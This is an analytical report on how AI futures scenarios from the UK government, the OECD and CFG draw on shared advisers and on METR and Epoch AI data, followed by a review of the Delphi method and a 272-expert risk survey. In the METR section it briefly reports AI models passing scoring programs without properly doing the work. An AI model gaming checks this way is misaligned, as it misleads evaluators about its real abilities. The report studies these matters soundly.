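Even the slowest UK scenario includes continued progress because a capability score of 1 on the scoring scale already means a substantial improvement on today's systems. In both slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. The office's first general finding, that capabilities will continue to increase, was therefore an assumption built into every scenario from the start. That assumption rests on a long review of evidence and has held up well so far.

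An assumption like this can become stronger when others reuse the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own planning and assumed high capability, because it wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped both slow scenarios. A reader who found highly capable AI in every one of the department's scenarios might treat that as more evidence of fast progress, although the department had not assessed whether progress would be fast.

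More such reuse is likely because the office wants its scenarios to serve as a "shared baseline" across government, and 13 departments and agencies took part in its workshops. A shared baseline should make their plans easier to compare, but if they later publish similar views of AI in 2030, those views would not be 13 independent opinions.

### The OECD's stalled future

The four main OECD scenarios differ in how fast AI improves. Hobbs and colleagues call them Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. They developed the scenarios by reviewing research, extending trends and interviewing nine technical experts, rather than by combining uncertainties and pruning the results. An OECD expert group reviewed the drafts. Hobbs and colleagues scored each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects. Each scenario has two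 variants. In one variant, "Forgetful AI", systems become creative and good at monitoring their own reasoning but still can't learn durably from experience.

The UK update has no equivalent of Progress Stalls, in which the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Hobbs and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that scenario. Useful new algorithms had appeared regularly for years, and even disappointing returns from larger models would probably bring some improvement. The experts they asked about 2030 gave forecasts that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Hobbs and colleagues kept Progress Stalls because some experts considered it plausible.

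The OECD set included a scenario in which progress stalls. This was useful, even though the scenario was already out of date when the paper appeared, because later measurements could count against it and in favour of the others. The British scale cannot be tested in this way.

The OECD's fastest scenario, Progress Accelerates, uses the same kind of superexponential curve as the original *AI 2027* forecast, with each doubling of AI's time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. The scenario's date depends on that 10% figure, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as "relatively arbitrary". They show that AI would reach the scenario's level in 2027 if the figure were 30%, in 2034 if it were 3%, and in 2037 if the doubling time stayed constant. The scenario is a reasonable picture of fast progress, but it offers no separate evidence that such progress will arrive by 2030.

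The OECD paper also gives only limited support to the claim that very fast progress comes from automated AI research. In its Progress Accelerates scenario, AI's contribution to its own development is one of three causes, alongside larger models and new breakthroughs by researchers. The paper cites a trial in which experienced programmers worked about 20% slower with AI tools while believing the tools had sped them up. The trial used tools from early 2025, and METR's recent estimate for Anthropic suggests a speedup instead. But the paper had a reason for caution at the time, and it didn't simply repeat the story in which AI takes over research and progress accelerates.

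The OECD paper has little or nothing on most of the other recurring claims. It mentions market concentration and geopolitical fragmentation as factors that could speed up or slow down progress, but its scenarios don't describe an arms race, a stolen model or a late government response. It would be a mistake to count the OECD as a third organisation that agrees with CFG and the British government on those three points.

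### Nine questions and 512 futures

CFG used morphological analysis on a larger scale for the set it published in July 2025. It started with 25 factors and kept nine, which it treated as yes-or-no questions:

- Can AI agents reliably do routine office tasks?
- Can AI speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a reliable way to align AI that is too advanced for people to check?
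- Is the US less than a year ahead of China?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Has someone published the weights of a very large model?
- Have the US and China both launched major national projects to beat each other?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, made a binding agreement to restrict AI development?

Nine such questions give 2⁹, or 512, possible futures. The questions determine much of what the scenarios can be about. Two of them mention the US and China by name, and a third requires both to sign an agreement. CFG left out job losses because it considered them mainly a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes, and public backlash because it considered that mainly a cause of other things, such as an international agreement. The UK made job losses one of its six uncertainties. If CFG's scenarios contain more about geopolitics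 than about unemployment, that is partly a result of which questions it chose.

CFG then discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. CFG spells out four rules:

| Combination that CFG discarded | Reason |
|---|---|
| A US-China arms race without automated AI research | Without very rapid gains, AI would probably not become a high enough security priority |
| An unsolved alignment problem without automated AI research | AI would probably be less capable, so misalignment would matter less |
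| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policymakers |
| One clear leader and a narrow American lead over China, without an international agreement | The two were thought to contradict each other |

Applied literally, these rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical futures, mostly by discussing which differences would matter to policymakers. It had expected roughly that many. The final set therefore depended heavily on the team's judgment of what was important.

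### When a rule looks like a finding

The rule about arms races shows how a pruning decision can be mistaken for a result. Of the 512 original combinations, 256 contain an arms race, and AI research is automated in half of those. After CFG applies the rule, AI research is automated in every arms-race combination that remains.

In CFG's scenarios, an arms race never happens without automated AI research, because CFG adopted a rule that excludes that combination. Its reason was that governments probably wouldn't make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research would bring. The pattern is only as well supported as that reason. Someone who reads only the finished scenarios could conclude that automation triggers arms races, and a policymaker might decide that there is no need to worry about one until AI can do research.

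That reason is plausible but open to dispute, and the UK team seems to have disagreed with it. In its Open Frontier scenario, AI speeds up research without fully automating it, yet the world has split into American and Chinese spheres of influence, cyberwarfare is driving escalation, and conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips. This doesn't flatly contradict CFG, whose definition of an arms race requires both governments to have launched huge projects. Still, two teams that used the same method disagreed about how intense rivalry could get without automated research. Dropping CFG's rule while keeping the other three would restore 42 combinations, at least some of which are worth developing into scenarios.

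CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse were more useful for policy and it wanted to keep the set manageable. The wave of automated hacking in CFG's open-weight ending is therefore not evidence that publishing weights leads to disaster.

Taken literally, CFG's rule about clear leaders excludes any future in which China is clearly ahead and there is no international agreement, which CFG may not have intended. CFG's list of parameters defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, but its explanation of the rule describes it as at least a year. Under the list's definition, even if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, the leading American developer would still count as "less than a year ahead". A reader could mistake the exclusion for a considered judgment that China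 won't take the lead.

These criticisms are possible only because CFG published its rules. A team that picks its scenarios in a meeting excludes just as many, but outsiders usually can't reconstruct what it left out.

### Tracing the links

CFG lists Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" among the works that inspired its approach, and credits the story with early hints about which factors to track, such as computing power and competition between organisations. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who gave feedback on CFG's drafts. CFG also used *AI 2027*'s forecast of computing power as an upper limit for its own estimates, so their similar figures can't count as two independent estimates. *AI 2027* has the leading company's computing power growing 3.4-fold a year, and CFG assumed initial growth of between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold in the largest training runs, depending on the scenario.

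While writing its scenarios, CFG took part in the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group where researchers from several civil society organisations met regularly to share ideas and criticise each other's work. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation with its own scenario programme, founded the group. CFG doesn't name the other members.

The UK government's 2023 scenarios probably had little influence on CFG's choice of futures, because they were not published until April 2025, when CFG was finishing its work. CFG writes that their publication "further validated" its choice of morphological analysis, but it had already chosen the method, partly because Norwegian defence planners had used it. The shared method is not evidence that either set is right about AI.

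The three scenario sets share contributors, but checking citations alone would miss this connection because neither the OECD paper nor the UK update lists CFG's scenarios among its references. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty commented on CFG's scenarios and later wrote the OECD paper with colleagues. Hobbs also advised on the UK update, so he contributed to all three sets. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had been one of CFG's experts, advised on the UK update too.

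The OECD and British texts have a much closer connection. In the fastest scenario in each, robots guided by AI "can handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". In both descriptions of steady progress, AI does work that would take a person a month, needs high-level direction from people, and makes up for its weak learning with stored facts and regular retraining. Two teams might independently settle on a month, but they are very unlikely to write the same sentence about robots by chance.

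The UK update lists the OECD paper in its references, and the paper came out four months earlier, so the British team may have adapted it. Hobbs could also have supplied similar wording to both. Or the wording may have come through the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped produce the British update and employs Jonas Sandbrink, one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper. Whichever explanation is right, the two descriptions of what AI will be able to do in 2030 have a common source and should count as roughly one.

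The writing team of the *International AI Safety Report* advised Hobbs and colleagues, whose paper in turn contributed to the report's 2026 edition. Bengio, who chairs the report, was also one of the nine experts interviewed for the paper. The UK update also cites the 2026 edition as evidence that AI can outperform experts with doctorates on some science questions, and the 2025 edition on how people could lose control of AI.

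| Document | What it took from others | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 | Advice from more than 70 experts | Five uncertainties, five scenarios and discussions with the public |
| CFG, July 2025 | Ideas from "What 2026 looks like", computing forecasts from *AI 2027*, and risks from the *International AI Safety Report* | Nine precisely defined questions, year-by-year stories and published pruning rules |
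| Hobbs and colleagues, February 2026 | Input from the *International AI Safety Report*'s writing team | A stalled future, scores for nine abilities, and arguments for and against each scenario |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Foresight from the OECD paper | A much broader review of the evidence |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | The 2023 framework, descriptions of AI that match the OECD's, and evidence from the *International AI Safety Report* | A separate treatment of job losses, economic assumptions and a more hopeful scenario |

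The British references lead to both the OECD paper and the *International AI Safety Report*, which partly support each other because the report covers far more research than the OECD paper. But some of the same people helped with both documents' accounts of how AI might develop by 2030, and the OECD doesn't specify which of the report's conclusions its scenarios informed. The safest approach is to trace each claim to its original study.

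The links matter much less for other subjects. The OECD paper contains no unemployment forecast, so the UK update's account of job losses comes from other sources. On rivalry between countries, the UK's 2023 set and CFG's are probably the most independent pair here, because different teams wrote them and CFG had mostly finished before the UK set came out. Both feature rivalry prominently, which is modest evidence that people who think about AI policy consider it important. It is weaker evidence that an arms race will happen, because each team had made international relations one of its basic questions.

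### Why the teams should still talk to each other

Contact between teams can make their scenarios better. CFG originally assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Its reviewers suggested that the rival countries might be more cautious and settle into a long standoff, so CFG wrote both endings, which made its set more varied. Reviewers of the British scenarios likewise objected that the 2023 framework mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs, so the update treats the two separately.

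Suppose three teams work in isolation and each typically misjudges the date of some development by five years. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be off by 2.9 years. Now suppose the teams criticise each other's drafts, which reduces each team's typical error to three years but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.8. The average will still typically be off by 2.8 years. But most officials will read only one of the three estimates, and the typical error of the one they read falls from five years to three.

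Contact between the teams also makes their agreement weaker evidence. It is harmful if it makes the teams more alike without making them more accurate. If each team's typical error stayed at five years while the correlation between their errors rose to 0.8, the average of their estimates would typically be off by 4.7 years. The changes to CFG's arms race scenario and the British framework look like improvements, but nobody has measured whether contact made any of these scenario sets more accurate overall.

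Comparability is another benefit. The UK's three capability trajectories correspond to the OECD's three faster scenarios, so an official can take a description of AI from one and a discussion of its economic effects from the other. To compare the UK set with CFG's, the official would first have to work out whether a capability score of 3 includes the threefold speed-up in research that CFG asks about.

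Teams could keep most of these benefits and lose less independence by changing the order in which they work. CFG sent its first drafts to experts in September 2024 and held feedback sessions that November. If it had also published those drafts, readers could compare them with the final scenarios and see which ideas were CFG's own. The British office could likewise publish the 13 combinations that remained after pruning and the number of votes each received.

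## The METR and Epoch AI data behind many of the scenarios

The OECD and British scenario sets share advisers, and both also rely on time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit. The timelines forecast for *AI 2027* cites them too. METR publishes its data, so outsiders can check this evidence more thoroughly than they can check anyone's judgment about arms races. But an error in it could still shift the dates in all three documents in the same direction.

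### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the version used to produce the figures that the scenarios cite. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, and the longest takes a person about 30 hours.

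METR then pays professionals to do the tasks, typically with about four attempts at each, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these professionals to new hires or freelancers, because they have never seen the project. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

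An AI model attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes, a reflects the AI's ability, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b. If a is 4 and b is 0.5, the 50% time horizon is 2⁸ minutes, or a little over four hours. With the same values, the 80% time horizon is 37 minutes.

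The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs. An AI also doesn't have an even chance of completing every task at its time horizon. GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement. METR (2026) warned in a January note that improving at the hardest tasks can shorten an AI's 80% time horizon.

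### Where the measurements run out

When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the best models had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports faster growth since 2023, with METR's fitted doubling time at 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158).

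The 12-hour figure in the British report is for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the figure a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks, and it more often had to guess how long those would take people. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure literally. But in January she had predicted about 24 hours for the end of the year, and by March she already thought that was much too low.

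In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. According to Metavert, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, meaning the AI had satisfied the scoring program without properly doing the work.

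METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remained exponential on work that a program can check, but that METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The newest models were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

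*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the older data by ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error wouldn't affect the doubling time, because multiplying every time horizon by the same number shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The check couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and growth has been faster than it looks.

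Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty.

### Epoch AI's data and who uses it

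Epoch AI, a research group, collects data on AI models, chips, data centres, companies and benchmark scores. Developers seldom publish how much computing a training run used, so Epoch AI estimates it, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips, how long they ran and what share of their top speed they reached. Cost estimates combine these figures with hardware and electricity prices. An analyst who assumes that chips ran at 40% of their top speed when they ran at 30% will overstate the computing by a third. If every model's estimate is too high by the same proportion, the growth rate will still be right.

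Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, combines many benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty at the same time, much as an exam board can compare students who sat different papers. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this makes the index harder to interpret. An official who has never heard of METR can understand what twelve hours of skilled work means more easily than what an index score means.

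| Exercise | Use of the data |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s timelines forecast | Extends METR's trend on a curve that speeds up |
| AI Futures Project's later updates | Use METR's measurements to grade *AI 2027* and METR's report on Anthropic to revise dates |
| OECD scenarios | Extend METR's trend to help define four rates of progress |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Cites METR and Epoch AI on task length, and Epoch AI among its sources on AI companies' growth |
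| *International AI Safety Report* | Uses METR's chart as a key reference, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* |
| CFG scenarios | Took a ceiling for computing power from *AI 2027*; first drafts came before METR's measure |
| British scenarios of 2023 and the 43 Intelligence Rising games | Could not have used time horizons, which METR first published in March 2025 |

The last two rows show that the expectation of rising capability is older than METR's chart. The earlier exercises don't independently confirm that expectation, since Intelligence Rising wrote rising capability into its rules. But the more recent exercises can't all have got the idea from METR.

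The British authors put limited weight on the chart and say that their faster scenarios are not a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark.

### From 12 hours to a working month

Small choices in reading the chart can change a scenario's date by more than a year. The Government Office for Science reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every 3.1 months. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes another 3.8 doublings.

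| Starting point in February 2026 | Time per doubling | Months until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3.1 months (the British figures) | 12 |
| 12 hours | 4.2 months (METR's fit since 2023) | 16 |
| 12 hours | 7 months (the trend published in 2025) | 27 |
| 5.3 hours | 4.2 months | 21 |
| 66 hours | 4.2 months | 6 |

An AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month would therefore arrive in early 2027 on the British figures and in spring 2028 on the older trend. Two scenario teams could cite the same organisation and still disagree by 15 months, and teams that agree on a date may do so because they chose the same trend line.

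The British pace is faster than METR's fit partly because it comes from only two points. GPT-4, released in March 2023, also had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Counting from GPT-4 gives 7.5 doublings in 35 months, and at that pace the time horizon reaches a working month after about 18 months instead of 12. Almost three of those doublings lie between 4 and 30 minutes, in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI.

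*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to estimate when time horizons will reach the same 167-hour month. It leaves out models with time horizons above 16 hours and recalculates the date 10,000 times with different selections of models. The resulting range reflects uncertainty from which models METR happened to measure but not uncertainty in the tasks, so the true range should be wider.

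### Do other measurements agree?

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its numbers from METR, so a report that cites both organisations for the length of task AI can do may be relying on only one measurement. The two reanalyses are more useful as confirmation because they test METR's statistics, but they use METR's tasks, so any problem with those tasks would affect them too.

Data from inside AI companies come closer to an independent check. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how its coding agents perform on research work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

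A 46% success rate suggests a 50% time horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, well short of the 12 hours METR measured for a model released nine months earlier. If the gap is fivefold and stays that size, it delays milestones in real research by about ten months, assuming time horizons keep growing at the pace METR has recently measured. That delay matters a lot for a scenario set in 2027 and much less for one set in 2040.

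Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is far larger. He finds that extrapolating METR's trend to September gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

Naam is right that tidy tasks make AI look more capable than it is, and METR has found the same. But his 26.7-hour figure was converted from ECI scores and is well above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considered its measurements reliable. The 80% level is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If a fifth of the jobs employees give an AI were impossible, no model could reliably reach 80% at any task length. The slower growth is the more serious part of his objection, although four months at one company isn't long enough to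 settle it.

Epoch AI's own tests raise a similar doubt about its index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models in the title, which have the highest scores on the ECI.

METR also looked beyond software and found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. But Nguyen and Fithian mention that in METR's video understanding tests, how long a task took people barely predicted whether AI would succeed at it, and that another team found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The measurements show AI improving quickly, but they differ on how much ordinary work it can already do. Anyone writing a scenario needs to know that before putting a date on mass unemployment or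 automated research.

### Which of the seven claims the data support

The data directly support the claim that AI capability keeps rising, at least for software and other work that a program can check. They can't show that the rise will continue until 2030, but after several years of exponential growth, a sudden stop is a poor default assumption.

They support the claim about automated AI research less directly. METR explained in its January note that a time horizon doesn't convert easily into a research speed-up, because the speed-up depends on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. The estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used evidence from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards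 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the estimate is based on a comparison of ECI scores, so it depends partly on Epoch AI's method as well as METR's.

Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the evidence strongly suggests full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but gives less support to the idea that progress would then run away. Runaway progress would require better AI to supply more research labour, that labour to produce more progress without running short of computing power for experiments, and that progress to yield still better AI. A doubling of speed means computing power was not already a severe bottleneck, but it could still become one later.

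These data provide little support for the remaining claims. METR's cybersecurity tasks show that AI is getting better at hacking, which makes a serious cyberattack more feasible, but they don't show who would launch one or whether it would be the first major crisis. Benchmark scores can show how far ahead the leading firms are today, but not whether rivalry will erode safety or whether governments will react late. On misalignment, METR (2026) stated in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. An exercise can therefore cite excellent capability data and still have no measurements to support its other claims.

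### Funding and ties to scenario authors

METR accepts donations and evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Open Philanthropy, which RAND names as a donor for Robot Insurgency, has also been a major funder of Epoch AI. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and Epoch AI disclosed this only after the benchmark came out. None of this shows that a funder altered a trend line, and public data would make such a change fairly easy to catch.

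METR has close personal ties to the AI Futures Project. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original time-horizon paper, took part in the two variants of the *AI 2027* game that had opposite winners. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the *AI 2027* timelines forecast and contributed to METR's November update. METR's *February 2026 progress report* mentions a researcher's simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model of when AI research will be almost fully automated. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments.

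These ties matter little for the time horizons, because anyone can download the data and fit their own curve to it. They matter more for forecasts, because a METR researcher and the AI Futures Project may reach similar dates as a result of starting from the same model.

METR's access to AI companies comes with limits on what it can publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, though METR signed off on the final text. In the October assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and listed important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But scenario authors who cite the estimated doubling of Anthropic's speed have to trust METR for much of it, so scenarios that use the estimate share a source as well as evidence.

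## The Delphi method and a 2026 study of 272 experts

METR's measurements can't settle whether rivalry will erode safety or governments will react late, so every exercise relies on judgment for these questions. The Delphi method collects judgments from many experts while limiting how much the most senior or talkative can sway the rest.

### How a Delphi study works

From RAND's early days, its researchers looked for better ways to combine expert opinions. In 1953, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added the step that became central to the Delphi method, which was to show the experts a summary of the group's answers and then ask them again. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the goal as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of the group.

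*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features of the technique: anonymity, repeated rounds with feedback, and a group answer that is a statistic, such as the median of the final round. Organisers typically stop when answers barely change from one round to the next, according to *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023). The panel has settled by then, but its answer could still be wrong.

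*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method in which the organisers invited anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group to defend it or reconsider. This is a good way to find out what a lone dissenter knows, but it also makes agreeing easier than dissenting, because only dissenters have to explain themselves.

### Why the answers draw together

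*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that answers in RAND's early experiments usually converged, and that a wide initial spread shrank with every round. One possible reason is learning, where an expert reads a good argument and changes their mind. Another is conformity, where an expert sees that they are far from the group and moves closer without learning anything about the subject.

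Answers can also converge because dissenters drop out. Suppose eight experts put the chance of a disaster at 10% and two put it at 60%, for an average of 20%. If those two skip the final round, the average falls to 10% and the remaining answers all agree, although nobody has changed their mind.

Dalkey could partly separate learning from conformity because he asked questions with known answers. In 1968, he and his colleagues put about 350 almanac-style questions to 14 groups of students in Los Angeles. How much people changed their answers depended on how far they had started from the group's median, as conformity would predict. But it also depended on how far they had started from the truth, which is hard to explain by conformity alone and suggests that people had some sense of how much they knew. Organisers of a study of AI risks can measure only the distance from the median, because they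 don't know the true answers.

In the same experiments, groups whose first answers were more widely spread had larger average errors. The initial spread is therefore a useful guide to how much to trust a panel. The spread after feedback is less useful, because feedback narrows it whether or not it reduces the error.

### What critics and experiments found

Dalkey's groups became more accurate after anonymous feedback more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make them less accurate. But five years later RAND itself published a harsh critique of the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman looked at about 150 Delphi studies and saw "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He criticized their vague questions and snap judgments, and cited considerable evidence that experts' answers were often no different from laypeople's. He wanted governments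 and companies to stop using Delphi until someone had validated it. He conceded that he had not proven most Delphi results unreliable, and he did not systematically compare Delphi with competing methods.

Fred Woudenberg reached a similar verdict in *An evaluation of Delphi*, a 1991 review of the method's use for numerical estimates. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, and concluded that panels agreed mainly because people felt pressure to conform to the group statistic.

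The best evidence in Delphi's defence comes from a later review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999), which counted studies comparing Delphi panels with simple averages of judgments from people who never interacted. Delphi did better in twelve studies, worse in two, and tied in two. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would win at least 12 of the 14 untied comparisons less than 1% of the time. Against ordinary discussion groups, Delphi won five comparisons, lost one and tied two. This is weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce at least five wins in six untied comparisons about 11% of the time. These counts don't show how large the improvements were, and the review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

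The critics could be right about conformity even if Delphi improves accuracy. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people guess 40, 80, 90, 120 and 170. Everyone then moves halfway to the median of 90, purely to fit in. This cuts their average individual error from 36 to 19, but it also shifts the group's average from 100 to 95 and makes the group look much more certain.

For the 2011 paper *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, and had them answer each question five times. Some students answered without seeing anyone else's estimates, while the rest saw either the group average or everyone's estimates. Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate.

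Later work was more encouraging. Simon Farrell reanalysed the data the same year and found that individual students had become more accurate. In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported a larger experiment in which people saw the answers of a few contacts. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average did improve, because people with accurate answers revised them less. When one person was connected to everybody, the average moved towards that person's answer, which could make it more or less accurate.

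Anonymity removes only some of the pressure on experts, because they can still see which answers are popular. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panellists may also treat a colleague's confidence as a mark of status, although it is a poor guide to expertise. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence in a Delphi-like experiment, even though participants saw only a summary of the group's answers and had an incentive to admit ignorance.

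### Five checks on a Delphi study

A reader who wants to know what a panel's agreement is worth can check five things:

1. Did the organisers publish the first-round answers? These are the only ones that experts gave before seeing each other's.
2. Did feedback make the panel more accurate? To find out, organisers can mix in questions whose answers they already know or soon will.
3. Did people move because of arguments or towards the median? Organisers could show half the panel only the arguments and the other half only the median, then compare.
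4. Did the people who dropped out start with different views from those who stayed?
5. Does the average hide separate camps, for example by profession or region?

Few AI exercises are published in enough detail to make such checks worthwhile, but the study of 24 AI risks by Saeri and colleagues is.

### Who the experts were

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. They emailed people in a database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put out a public form for volunteers, and approached others through their networks. Of the 826 people they invited by email or nomination, 163 (20%) completed the survey. They couldn't calculate a response rate for the other routes.

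To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. All but three of the 272 had worked on AI risk for at least two years.

At this response rate, differences in who chose to reply could have skewed the results substantially. Suppose half of those invited put the chance of some catastrophe at 25% and the other half at 5%. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second replied, the response rate would still be 20%, but the panel's average estimate would be 20% instead of the 15% average among everyone invited. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually concerned. Experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, so most of those rating dangerous capabilities had already decided that the subject was worth studying.

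The panel overlaps with the other exercises. Many of the study's 188 co-authors were panellists, and the co-authors include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who advised on the CFG and British scenarios, Max Reddel of CFG, and staff from RAND, Mila and Convergence Analysis. Saeri co-wrote the study of the 43 Intelligence Rising games. A handful of people can't move the average of a panel this large by much. Shared reading probably matters more. If it gave the experts' errors a correlation of even 0.2, the average of all 272 would be about as reliable as that of five independent experts.

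The study's funding is more independent than its panel. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on how they collected or analysed the data.

### What they rated

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

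Between rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's answers, other people's anonymous comments, and a summary of those comments. In the supplement's example, about misaligned AI, a language model wrote the summary. Any point the model overstated or left out would affect everyone who relied on the summary. The twelve original comments were available underneath, so a careful panellist could check the summary against them.

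The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, so a global collapse of democracy counted as catastrophic alongside a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. Two experts who both gave 20% might have been thinking of quite different events. The money threshold is also much easier to reach than the others. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of these risks already cost more than that each year.

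The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, carrying on as now (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

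Their severity scores are all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so the order means very little. Environmental harm and unemployment also stayed above 10% with pragmatic efforts, although neither made the top five. Experts thought the public and AI users were most exposed to the risks, and that governments and developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for addressing them.

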